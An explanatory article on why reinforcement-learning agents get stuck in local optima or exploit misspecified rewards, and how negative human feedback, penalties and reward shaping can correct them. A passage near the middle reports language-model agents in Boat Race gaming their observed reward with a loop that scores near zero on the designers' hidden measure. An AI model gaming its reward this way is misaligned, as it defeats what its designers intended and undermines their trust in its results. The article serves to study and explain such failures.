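# Negative human feedback for reinforcement-learning agents stuck in local optima

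## How a learning agent comes to settle for the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designers attach to events, such as +10 for reaching a destination. Agents often find a way to earn reward that nobody wanted, and then keep to it. One remedy is negative human feedback, in which a person watches the agent and signals that a behaviour is wrong. The training procedure turns that signal into a lower reward, a separate penalty, or a push to try something else. How well this works depends on why the agent settled on the behaviour.

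### Reward, return and action values

At each step, the agent is in a *state*, such as a position in a room, and takes an *action*, such as moving left. It then enters a new state and receives a reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of a run.

Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with later rewards scaled down:

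return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The formula 1/(1 − γ) also shows roughly how many steps ahead the agent's learning reaches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the "effective horizon". It is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

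The agent also needs an estimate of what an action is worth beyond its immediate reward. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return expected after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from there. Q-learning, the usual introductory algorithm, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and the action, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. A reward at the end of a route first raises the value of the last move, then on a later visit the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser tool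 that shows these updates live on a five-by-five grid. With γ set to 0, the agent never learned the way to its goal, because no value passed back along the route. When a problem has too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead. A learned model of action values is called a *critic*.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never learn about the others, so training includes *exploration*. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

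### A robot at a glass wall

Suppose a robot faces a glass wall with its goal visible on the other side. To draw it toward the goal, its designers have set a reward of 1 for every step it spends pressing against the glass, which is as near as it can get in a straight line. The robot can also reach the goal in six moves by going through an open doorway to one side. The first five moves earn nothing, and the sixth earns the goal reward and ends the run.

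At γ = 0.9, pressing forever is worth 10. The goal reward arrives on the sixth move, so it is discounted five times, and the detour is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 times the goal reward.

| Goal reward | Value of pressing | Value of the detour | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 11.8 | Take the detour |
| 15 | 10 | 8.86 | Press against the glass |

The two options are equally good when the goal reward is about 16.9. Someone watching a robot that has learned to press cannot tell whether the goal reward is above or below that number. If the goal reward is 20, the best policy under the reward is the one the designers want, but the robot has not discovered that policy. This is an *exploration failure*. If the goal reward is 15, pressing is the best policy under the reward as written, and the fault is a *misspecified reward*.

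Making the robot more far-sighted favours pressing against the glass, because the goal reward comes once while the reward at the glass keeps coming. At γ = 0.95 and a goal reward of 20, pressing is worth 20 and the detour 15.5. An engineer who raised γ to help the robot find the doorway would turn an exploration failure into a misspecified reward, since pressing would then be worth more than the detour.

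### When the agent never finds the better behaviour

Suppose the goal reward is 20 and the robot currently presses whenever it is at the glass and heads back there whenever it is not. Stepping aside and back earns nothing before pressing resumes, so stepping aside has an action value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, compared with 10 for continuing to press. Going two steps away and back reduces the value to 6.6. Every short excursion lowers the return, and the one that would raise it takes six correct moves in a row. Pressing is therefore a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves the policy, although a very different policy would do better.

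Random exploration does not help much here. With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, the robot has a 0.025 probability of making any particular move that its estimates disfavour. To reach the reward of 20, it must make six particular moves of this kind in a row, which has a probability of about one in four billion. Until it does so once, the reward does not affect any of its estimates.

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) call a local optimum stable if further training returns every policy in some neighbourhood to it. This neighbourhood is its basin of attraction. Rewarding an agent for being close to a goal creates stable local optima wherever the agent must first move away from the goal to reach it. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent trained with this kind of reward never reached the goal.

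Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy's parameters to improve the expected return, can also get stuck. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, DeWeese and Qu (2026) explain why with an example that has two states, left and right. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, crossing in either direction costs 2, and staying on the right costs 0. The policy has one parameter, the probability θ of choosing "right", which is the same in both states. The discount factor γ is 0.8.

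Starting on the left, an agent that always chooses "left" incurs a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, while one that always chooses "right" incurs a single penalty of 2. But the gradient at θ = 0 reflects the effect of choosing "right" once and then going back to "left". That detour incurs 2 for crossing, 0.8 × 2 for crossing back and 0.64 × 5 for staying left afterwards, or 6.8 in total. Since 6.8 is worse than 5 and this policy spends nearly all its time on the left, θ stays at 0. Near θ = 0, a trajectory with m choices of "right" has a probability of at most θᵐ, so trajectories with two or more such choices contribute nothing to the derivative at θ = 0. The update therefore leaves out the benefit of any plan that helps only when the agent follows it for several steps.

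The example relies on a policy that cannot distinguish the two states. Without such a restriction, ordinary policy gradients converge to the best policy if the starting states cover the problem well enough. DeWeese and Qu show that when coverage is poor, training can still get stuck on a worse policy.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare the better behaviour has to be before training misses it, using small language models that play text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Under these rules, the hammer becomes the better choice after the key has failed twice. Their algorithm makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle and scores each against the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

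The researchers wrote the models' initial training data, so they could set how often it showed the switch at that moment. When the switch appeared in 1 decision in 23, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Those runs ended up worse than they started, because reward kept strengthening the key and the hammer's already small probability fell by a quarter to a half. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups, calculated before training, in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of success. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch even at 1 in 232. Some exploration failures are therefore due only to too few attempts, though the robot at the glass, with odds of one in four billion, would need a great many.

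### When the unwanted behaviour is the best policy

More attempts do not fix a misspecified reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) call a written reward misspecified if its best policy earns a lower true return than the best policy under the true reward. The true reward expresses what the designers actually want, and nobody can observe it directly. With a goal reward of 15, even an agent that learned perfectly would press against the glass forever.

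The best-known documented example involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep its balance and steer to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected reward on the half of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

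Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the trap with a row of states that has a reward of 100 at the far end. Every move gives a reward of −1, and every move toward the goal adds 3. One move forward and one back therefore total (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps moving back and forth collects an unlimited total, while it can collect the 100 only once. If moves away from the goal also subtracted 3, the same loop would total −2, the same as with no extra reward.

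Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 × 20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned 1. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at reaching the goal, because it had found a cycle of moves that kept earning reward. It was learning correctly, since the cycle was worth more than reaching the goal. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left for ever is worth about 50, while going straight to the goal is worth about 32 if the goal itself earns 1, as it does in the version of the task that Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) used in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

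In all of these cases the designers rewarded a means (progress, nearness) as if it were the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how slight this error can be. Its example has a waiting state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. After each visit to the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state and takes a long time to leave. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of M/20, the agent can stay there and collect M/20 on every step. If a round trip to the goal takes a hundred steps, travelling earns only about M/100 per step. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to stay in the intermediate state, where the true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in that environment.

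The example works only if the means is easy to hold on to and the end is hard to revisit, which is roughly true at the glass wall too. Designers often deliberately reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues prove that the error can also arise when an algorithm learns the reward from people's choices, because people tend to favour states they expect to lead to something good.

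### Telling the two faults apart

Changing the pit reward in Jueng's grid can produce either an exploration failure or a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The agent starts in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner earns 10, each ordinary step earns −0.1, and two pits end the episode with a reward of −10. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, the trained agent went into a pit in all ten runs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, that route is worth about 4.0 and the route to the goal 6.38, so this is an exploration failure. A pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight, and falling in ends the episode before the agent gets any further. With a pit reward of +20, the agent again went into a pit in all ten runs, but here the pit is the best destination, worth 16.86. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng admits to first interpreting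 the +5 result as an agent exploiting a bad reward.

An exact computation of the best policy corrected that reading, but such a computation is feasible on a grid of 25 cells and infeasible for most real tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests easier checks: whether a random policy ever receives positive reward, whether a scripted expert can solve the task, and whether the reward lies beyond the effective horizon. The scripted expert is the most informative check for the robot. An engineer can drive the robot through the doorway by remote control, add up the reward as written, and compare the total with that of pressing. If the detour scores higher, the robot has an exploration failure. If it scores lower, the reward is probably at fault, although some better route might still exist.

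Watching an agent move away from the wanted behaviour during training does not by itself show why it does so. Harutyunyan and colleagues' agent moved away because the reward favoured something else, while the language models in the key-and-hammer puzzles did so because they hardly ever tried the wanted behaviour.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents built on language models of 7 and 14 billion parameters fell into a loop in Boat Race, a small test world where the agent should complete laps of a track. The loop earned about +22 of the reward the agents could observe, but close to 0 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, on which completed laps would score about +50. The paper attributes this to exploration, arguing that the agents were competent enough to go straight for the nearest reward and so tried nothing else. This explanation is sufficient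 only if proper laps would also have earned more than +22 in observed reward. If the loop earns as much as the laps do, an agent that explores more widely still has no reason to leave it.

### What a person can tell the agent

People can object to the robot's behaviour in several ways. A person giving *evaluative feedback* judges a behaviour good or bad without showing what to do instead, for example by pressing a "bad" button while the robot leans on the glass. A person expressing a *preference* judges one of two trajectories better than the other, such as a run through the doorway over a run spent at the glass. In an *intervention*, the person takes control, usually to correct the agent, and might steer the robot round to the doorway. A *danger label* marks a state the agent should avoid, such as contact with the glass.

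The person who presses the "bad" button usually does not know which fault is causing the behaviour. If the goal reward is 15, the signal has to change which policy is best, and a large enough penalty for pressing against the glass will do that. If the reward is 20, the detour is already the best policy, but the robot still has to get through the doorway for the first time. An intervention can take it through directly, while a "bad" signal can help only by making the glass less attractive. It also matters who gives the feedback. In many experiments, a program called a *simulated human* gives it instead of a person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, drew their preference labels from a statistical model of human choice.

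## What people penalise, when, and what they mean by it

Suppose a person presses the "bad" button while the robot leans on the glass. They might be judging the last action, warning about the next one, or complaining that the robot is doing worse than it did a minute ago. The easiest way to use the signal is to add −1 to the reward for that step and run Q-learning as before. This is correct if the person meant that the step was worth one unit less than the reward function assigns it, but hardly anybody means something so exact.

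Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, distinguish feedback, which concerns past actions, from guidance, which concerns future ones. They also distinguish numerical feedback, whose size matters, from feedback that is only a category such as "good" or "bad". A person's signal often differs from an ordinary reward, which is a number about past actions.

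### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal ran an early test of the difference in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They built a game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and Sophie ran ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. Eighteen people tried to teach her, and all but one succeeded. They could only drag a mouse up or down to send a number between −1 and 1, and click on an object to show that the message was about it. They could not tell her what to do or act for her.

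The clicks did not affect the learning. The researchers included them to find out what people meant, and many meant their feedback as guidance. For eight people, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object Sophie had just used. Fifteen of the 18 people praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to get her to pick it up. Q-learning credits such praise to whatever Sophie did last.

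On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most people already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so improvement in her baking does not explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have given up on negative messages because she seemed to ignore them. Q-learning changes an estimate after a "no", but the agent's behaviour may look the same for some time. If the second explanation is right, a robot that keeps pressing against the glass after several complaints will receive fewer, even though the person likes the behaviour no better.

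Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also found more praise than punishment when they re-examined the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The 46 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game.

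### TAMER: predicting the trainer's judgement

Knox and Stone had developed one of the first algorithms designed around human feedback, TAMER, in the late 2000s. It works in three steps:

1. It spreads each signal over the state-action pairs of the last fraction of a second, to allow for the person's reaction time.
2. It fits a model H(s, a) that predicts the judgement a person would give to action a in state s.
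3. It takes the action with the highest predicted judgement in the current state.

The agent never adds up future judgements, which amounts to setting γ to 0, so the trainer has to look ahead instead. A person who praises the robot's first step toward the doorway already knows where the step leads, so the robot can follow the route without having collected the goal reward. This avoids the exploration failure at the glass if the person judges enough of the steps. A single "bad" for pressing makes every other action look better than pressing, but once the robot has moved aside, nothing in the model favours the doorway over the way back. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this approach forces the trainer to micromanage.

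### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER assumes that people judge an action roughly the same way whatever the agent has been doing lately. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two runs, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the long route, and the researchers compared how participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

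| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the same step in the third |
| --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which is its action value minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state:

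A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +4 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 if it nearly always takes the best. As an agent settles on any action, that action's advantage approaches zero, so a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage gradually stops giving any.

The trainers' scores only roughly match the advantage. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average score. Its trainers may have been punishing the lack of progress.

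Their algorithm, COACH, applies each signal f directly to the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive f moves the policy in that direction, and a negative f moves it the opposite way. The person's feedback replaces the critic.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage, but only to a local optimum. Suppose, for example, that the trainer cares only about reaching the goal, and the robot returns to the glass from wherever it is. A first step aside then does not lead to the goal under the current policy, so its advantage is zero and a trainer following the formula would not praise it. A real person would probably praise it anyway, in anticipation, as Sophie's teachers did, and that departure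 from the formula would help the robot.

The researchers also trained a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, to perform five behaviours with a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes with COACH, although the trainer was one of the researchers. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget them. In one test of TAMER, the trainer first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, so TAMER came to predict a high judgement for staying. A single further reward was lower than the prediction, so the prediction fell below the one for moving forward, and the robot drove off. That reward had acted as a punishment, whereas under COACH any praise makes the action more likely.

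*Deep COACH* extended the method to neural networks that choose actions from raw images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) used it to teach a Minecraft agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred feedback signals. In the gold-block task, most of the feedback was negative and came early, and the trainers gave less as the agent improved. Sophie's teachers, by contrast, had given mostly praise, and more messages per action as training went on. But the Minecraft trainers were two of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked and had built it to react visibly to negative feedback, so the study doesn't show how an ordinary user would behave.

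The original COACH sometimes locked into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could dislodge it. Arumugam and colleagues suspected that the simple model linking images to actions was the cause. With a standard softmax policy, the update rule makes the problem worse, because the change in the agent's preference for an action is proportional to 1 − π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the action's probability. At a probability of 0.5 that factor is 0.5, and at 0.999 it is 0.001, so negative feedback has the least effect on the actions the agent is most likely to take. Deep COACH adds a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which lets a few feedback signals change the agent's most likely action.

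### What goes wrong when an agent adds feedback up

An agent with a high discount factor adds up the judgements it expects far into the future, so even a small surplus of praise matters. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each correct step in a maze whose exit is 19 steps away. At γ = 0.99, the whole route is worth about 17.4. If a loop in the maze averages just +0.5 per step, because the trainer praises steps forward more than they punish steps back, walking round it forever is worth 50. The circling bicycle had the same fault, but here a person supplies the reward live.

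Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits" and found them to be common. They first trained new agents to maximise the feedback predicted by models of 19 people from the hill-climbing task. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended at the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. However, the original trainers had been teaching short-sighted TAMER agents and might have judged a far-sighted one differently, so Knox and Stone ran a live study with 42 people and a 30-square maze, using discount factors from 0 to 1. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Trainers did adapt, with all of them giving more praise than punishment at γ = 0 and most giving more punishment than praise at γ = 0.99 or above. Even so, 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a loop that an agent with γ = 1 would never leave, including half of the models from people who had punished more than they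 praised.

Giving only negative feedback removes the loops but can teach the agent to end the run as soon as possible, even by failing. Suppose the goal is eight steps away, a pit is one step away, and both end the run. An impatient trainer gives −1 for every step and nothing for success. Without discounting, walking to the goal totals −8 and falling into the pit totals −1, so falling into the pit is the best policy. A reward of more than 7 for reaching the goal would make walking there the best policy, but the trainer has to think to add it.

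In both cases the problem arises because the run ends, so an agent can gain or avoid reward by choosing when to stop. Knox and Stone fix this by making the task *continuing*, so that reaching the goal or the pit sends the agent back to the start and later rewards still count. Adding a constant c to every reward then changes the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), and leaves their order unchanged. Constant negative feedback therefore no longer makes the pit attractive, but it also gives the agent no information about where to go.

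In an experiment with 107 people and the same maze, this removed most of the disadvantage of weighting future reward heavily. Agents with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, and they had learned something about the goal as well as the route. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents at γ = 0.99 found another way, but none with γ below 0.9 did.

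These agents recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is feasible with 30 squares. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that mostly updated squares near the agent, as algorithms for larger problems must. Agents using it took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for those that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made the nearby squares look better than distant ones, whose values were still zero. If so, praise was keeping the agent near where it started. They recommended short-sighted learning for practical use.

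### What silence means

Most of the time, people give no feedback. An algorithm that records each silence as a reward of zero will slowly erase a penalty, because the running average drifts back toward zero whenever the person doesn't repeat it. TAMER-like methods can instead skip the silent steps, but they then lose any information the silence carried.

*Strategy-aware Bayesian learning*, or SABL, uses probabilities instead. In this method, which Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. Then:

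P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Take ε = 0.2 and an action that is equally likely to be right or wrong. An explicit "no" raises the probability that it was wrong to 0.8. What silence does depends on the trainer:

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability of "wrong" after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praises, rarely scolds | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Scolds, rarely praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
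| Nearly always responds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

When a trainer mostly gives praise, withholding it is almost as informative as saying "no". I-SABL, an extended version of SABL, estimates the trainer's feedback habits during training from actions whose correctness it can already infer.

The researchers tested SABL and I-SABL with people who taught a virtual dog to run toward approaching rats, a task with 12 situations and 4 possible moves. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numbers. SABL assumed that trainers nearly always respond, so it learned nothing from silence, and its advantage must have come from treating feedback as evidence about which action was right. A second study, with amateur dog trainers, measured the value of silence more directly, and I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared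 with 23% for SABL.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted the sessions from these two studies by how the trainer gave feedback. In 125 sessions, the trainer mostly praised right actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In only 6, the trainer punished regularly and praised little, which is the pattern a designer of penalties might hope for.

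Each action in that task stood alone. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues point out that over many steps, silence can mean either "try something else" or "keep going". They had 30 people teach a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to a purple room. In about four in five cases, the trainer mostly stayed silent whether the dog was right or wrong. Among the rest, regular punishment with little praise was about four times as common as regular praise with little punishment. The dog often did the right thing unprompted, and people seem to have saved their feedback for its mistakes. A rule for interpreting silence that works in one task may therefore reverse the trainer's meaning in another.

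### Late signals

Negative feedback also arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is 6 to 24 decisions for a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds. COACH assigns each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, while TAMER spreads it over a window. Either method can assign a signal to the wrong action. Arumugam and colleagues saw a neural-network version of TAMER alternate between turning left and right because the windows for successive signals overlapped.

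A delay in feedback hardly matters while the robot is leaning on the glass, because its action half a second ago was the same as its action now. But once the robot moves, a punishment meant for the pressing can be applied to the first step aside, which is the step that most needs support. Peng and colleagues suspected a similar effect when their dog moved in small, quick steps. They thought it planned a different action after one punishment, but received a second punishment for the old action before it could carry out the new one. People who can take over the controls also act late, often only once progress has stalled.

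### The effort of giving feedback

A button with two settings is quick to use but gives little information per press, so a learner needs many presses. A finer scale does not guarantee more detailed information. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted clips of behaviour into rating classes, and some put only one clip into certain classes. The paper's method still learned nearly as well from these ratings as from simulated ones.

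Another way to get more signals is to ask for them. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 publications on robots that learn from the people around them, many of them pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. They then ran a virtual-reality experiment in which 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance from others. The question appeared after every third delivery for one group, while the other group could open it whenever they liked.

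The prompted group gave 9.2 answers each on average and the other group 5.2, with no credible difference in mental workload or in the time taken per answer. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones, so the prompted group gave only about 0.6 thumbs-downs per person, compared with roughly 1.2 in the other group. The volunteered answers also matched people's later reports of how safe they had felt far more closely. The prompt appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery, which may have invited approval, and an automatic stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". The robot followed a fixed navigation program throughout, so the experiment measured the quality of the feedback, not what a robot would learn from it.

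## How a penalty changes the agent's choice, and how large it must be

A penalty lowers the reward by a fixed amount whenever the agent does what the person rejects:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − p · h(s, a)

Here h(s, a) is 1 for rejected behaviour and 0 for everything else, and p is the size of the penalty. For the robot at the glass wall, h is 1 for pressing. The formula assumes that h marks only rejected behaviour, although a learned h often also marks good behaviour nearby.

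Each press now earns 1 − p, so pressing forever is worth 10(1 − p). If the goal reward is 15, the detour is worth 8.86 and becomes the better policy once p exceeds 0.114. This small penalty is enough because the robot incurs it on every step, and without it pressing forever is worth only 1.14 more than the detour. But people rarely react to every press. If the person reacts to one press in four, the average penalty per press is p/4, so p must exceed about 0.46.

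### Getting the robot to leave

Those thresholds determine which policy is better, but not when the robot will switch to it. Suppose the robot has only ever pressed, gives every untried action a value of 0, and always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It then compares 10(1 − p) for pressing with 0 for the detour, and keeps pressing until p exceeds 1. The goal reward does not affect this choice because the robot has never collected it.

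| What the penalty has to achieve | Person reacts to every press | Person reacts to one press in four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the detour the better policy (goal reward 15) | p above 0.114 | p above 0.46 |
| Make the greedy robot leave the glass | p above 1 | p above 4, on average |

The threshold is the same for a robot that accounts for short excursions. Without a penalty, stepping aside and straight back is worth 8.1, compared with 10 for pressing. The penalty multiplies both values by 1 − p, so pressing stays a local optimum until p reaches 1. Even with a goal reward of 20, which makes the detour the best policy without a penalty, the robot moves only if the penalty is above 1.

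Even then, the robot has not found the doorway. Once pressing is worth less than 0, it chooses at random among moves that all look equally good. With four moves and ε = 0.1, its chance of making the right six moves in a row is about one in 3,000. That is much higher than one in four billion, but the person may still have to wait a long time.

The estimate for pressing also takes time to fall. If it starts at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, a penalty of 2 on every press brings it below 0 after 69 presses, while a penalty of 11 does so after 10. If a person gives up after 20 penalties of 2, the estimate has fallen only to about 6.4, and it then starts climbing back toward 10.

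### When the harm is delayed or uncertain

A penalty for pressing takes effect immediately. But often an agent's action leads to harm only later, or only sometimes, and then the penalty has to be larger.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out the size for delayed harm. A car that is going too fast to stop has not hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision. Suppose harm follows within H steps of such a point of no return, and the agent then incurs a penalty C on every step forever. In the worst case, it collects the highest possible reward, r_max, on each of the H steps before the harm, while the safe alternative earns only the lowest, r_min. Safe actions still have higher action values if

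C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of ten steps, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and 1.87 when γ is 0.9. The agent with the lower γ needs a larger penalty because it discounts the harm more.

For uncertain harm, suppose a careful route costs 2 more than a careless one. If carelessness always ends in harm and care always prevents it, a penalty above 2 makes the careful route better. If care lowers the probability of harm by only 0.1, the penalty must exceed 20. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build this into a formula for tasks in which harm ends the run:

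penalty = (r_max − r_min) × D / K

D is the longest expected length of a run under any policy that eventually finishes. K, which the paper writes as C, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely.

Researchers tested penalties from 0 to 5 on a grid with a lava square, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents with small penalties ended up in the lava more often, and agents with large ones took longer to learn. The researchers' algorithm, which estimates the penalty during training, produced a larger penalty when random moves were more frequent.

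A penalty below the value given by the paper's formula can still produce a safe policy, although the paper states that it never does. For example, if the goal gives a reward of 1, the lava gives 0, and each is one step away, an agent heads for the goal with no penalty at all. The formula is better read as a cautious estimate than as an exact threshold.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that for systems without randomness, some finite penalty makes the best policy avoid failure wherever possible while otherwise doing the original task as well as it can. Every larger penalty has the same effect in theory, but an arbitrarily large one can cause poor exploration or numerical trouble during learning. They therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, though it usually can't be calculated because that requires a full model of the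 environment.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

An engineer who trusts the reward function may want the opposite guarantee, that feedback will speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that such feedback must take. The engineer assigns every state a number, its *potential* Φ, and adds this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

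F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Along a trajectory, each state's potential enters the return once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, including bad ones. The shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so it leaves their order unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments. An engineer who knows nothing about the environment therefore cannot safely use any other form.

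Suppose an engineer turns the person's dislike of the glass into a potential of −c there and 0 everywhere else. The robot loses 0.9c when it arrives at the glass. It receives 0.9 × (−c) + c = 0.1c on each step that it stays, and c when it leaves. Staying forever therefore adds 0.1c × 10 = c in total, the same as leaving at once. With c = 5 and a goal reward of 15, pressing is worth 15 and the detour 13.86. The gap is still 1.14, so the robot still chooses to press.

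Feedback in this form can never repair a misspecified reward, but the plain penalty of p per press can, because it lacks the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful robotics projects have added rewards directly, without the guarantee.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If the goal reward is 20, the best policy is already the desired one, but potential-based shaping can still help the robot find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that this shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial action values. It compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward, and the other doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its action values in each state s. Given the same experience, both change their estimates by the same amounts.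 They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between action values, as in ε-greedy exploration.

A potential of −c at the glass has the same effect as starting the value estimate of every action there at −c. This discourages a robot elsewhere in the room from going to the glass. It does not help a robot that is already pressing, because each press raises the estimate for pressing while the estimates for untried moves stay at −c.

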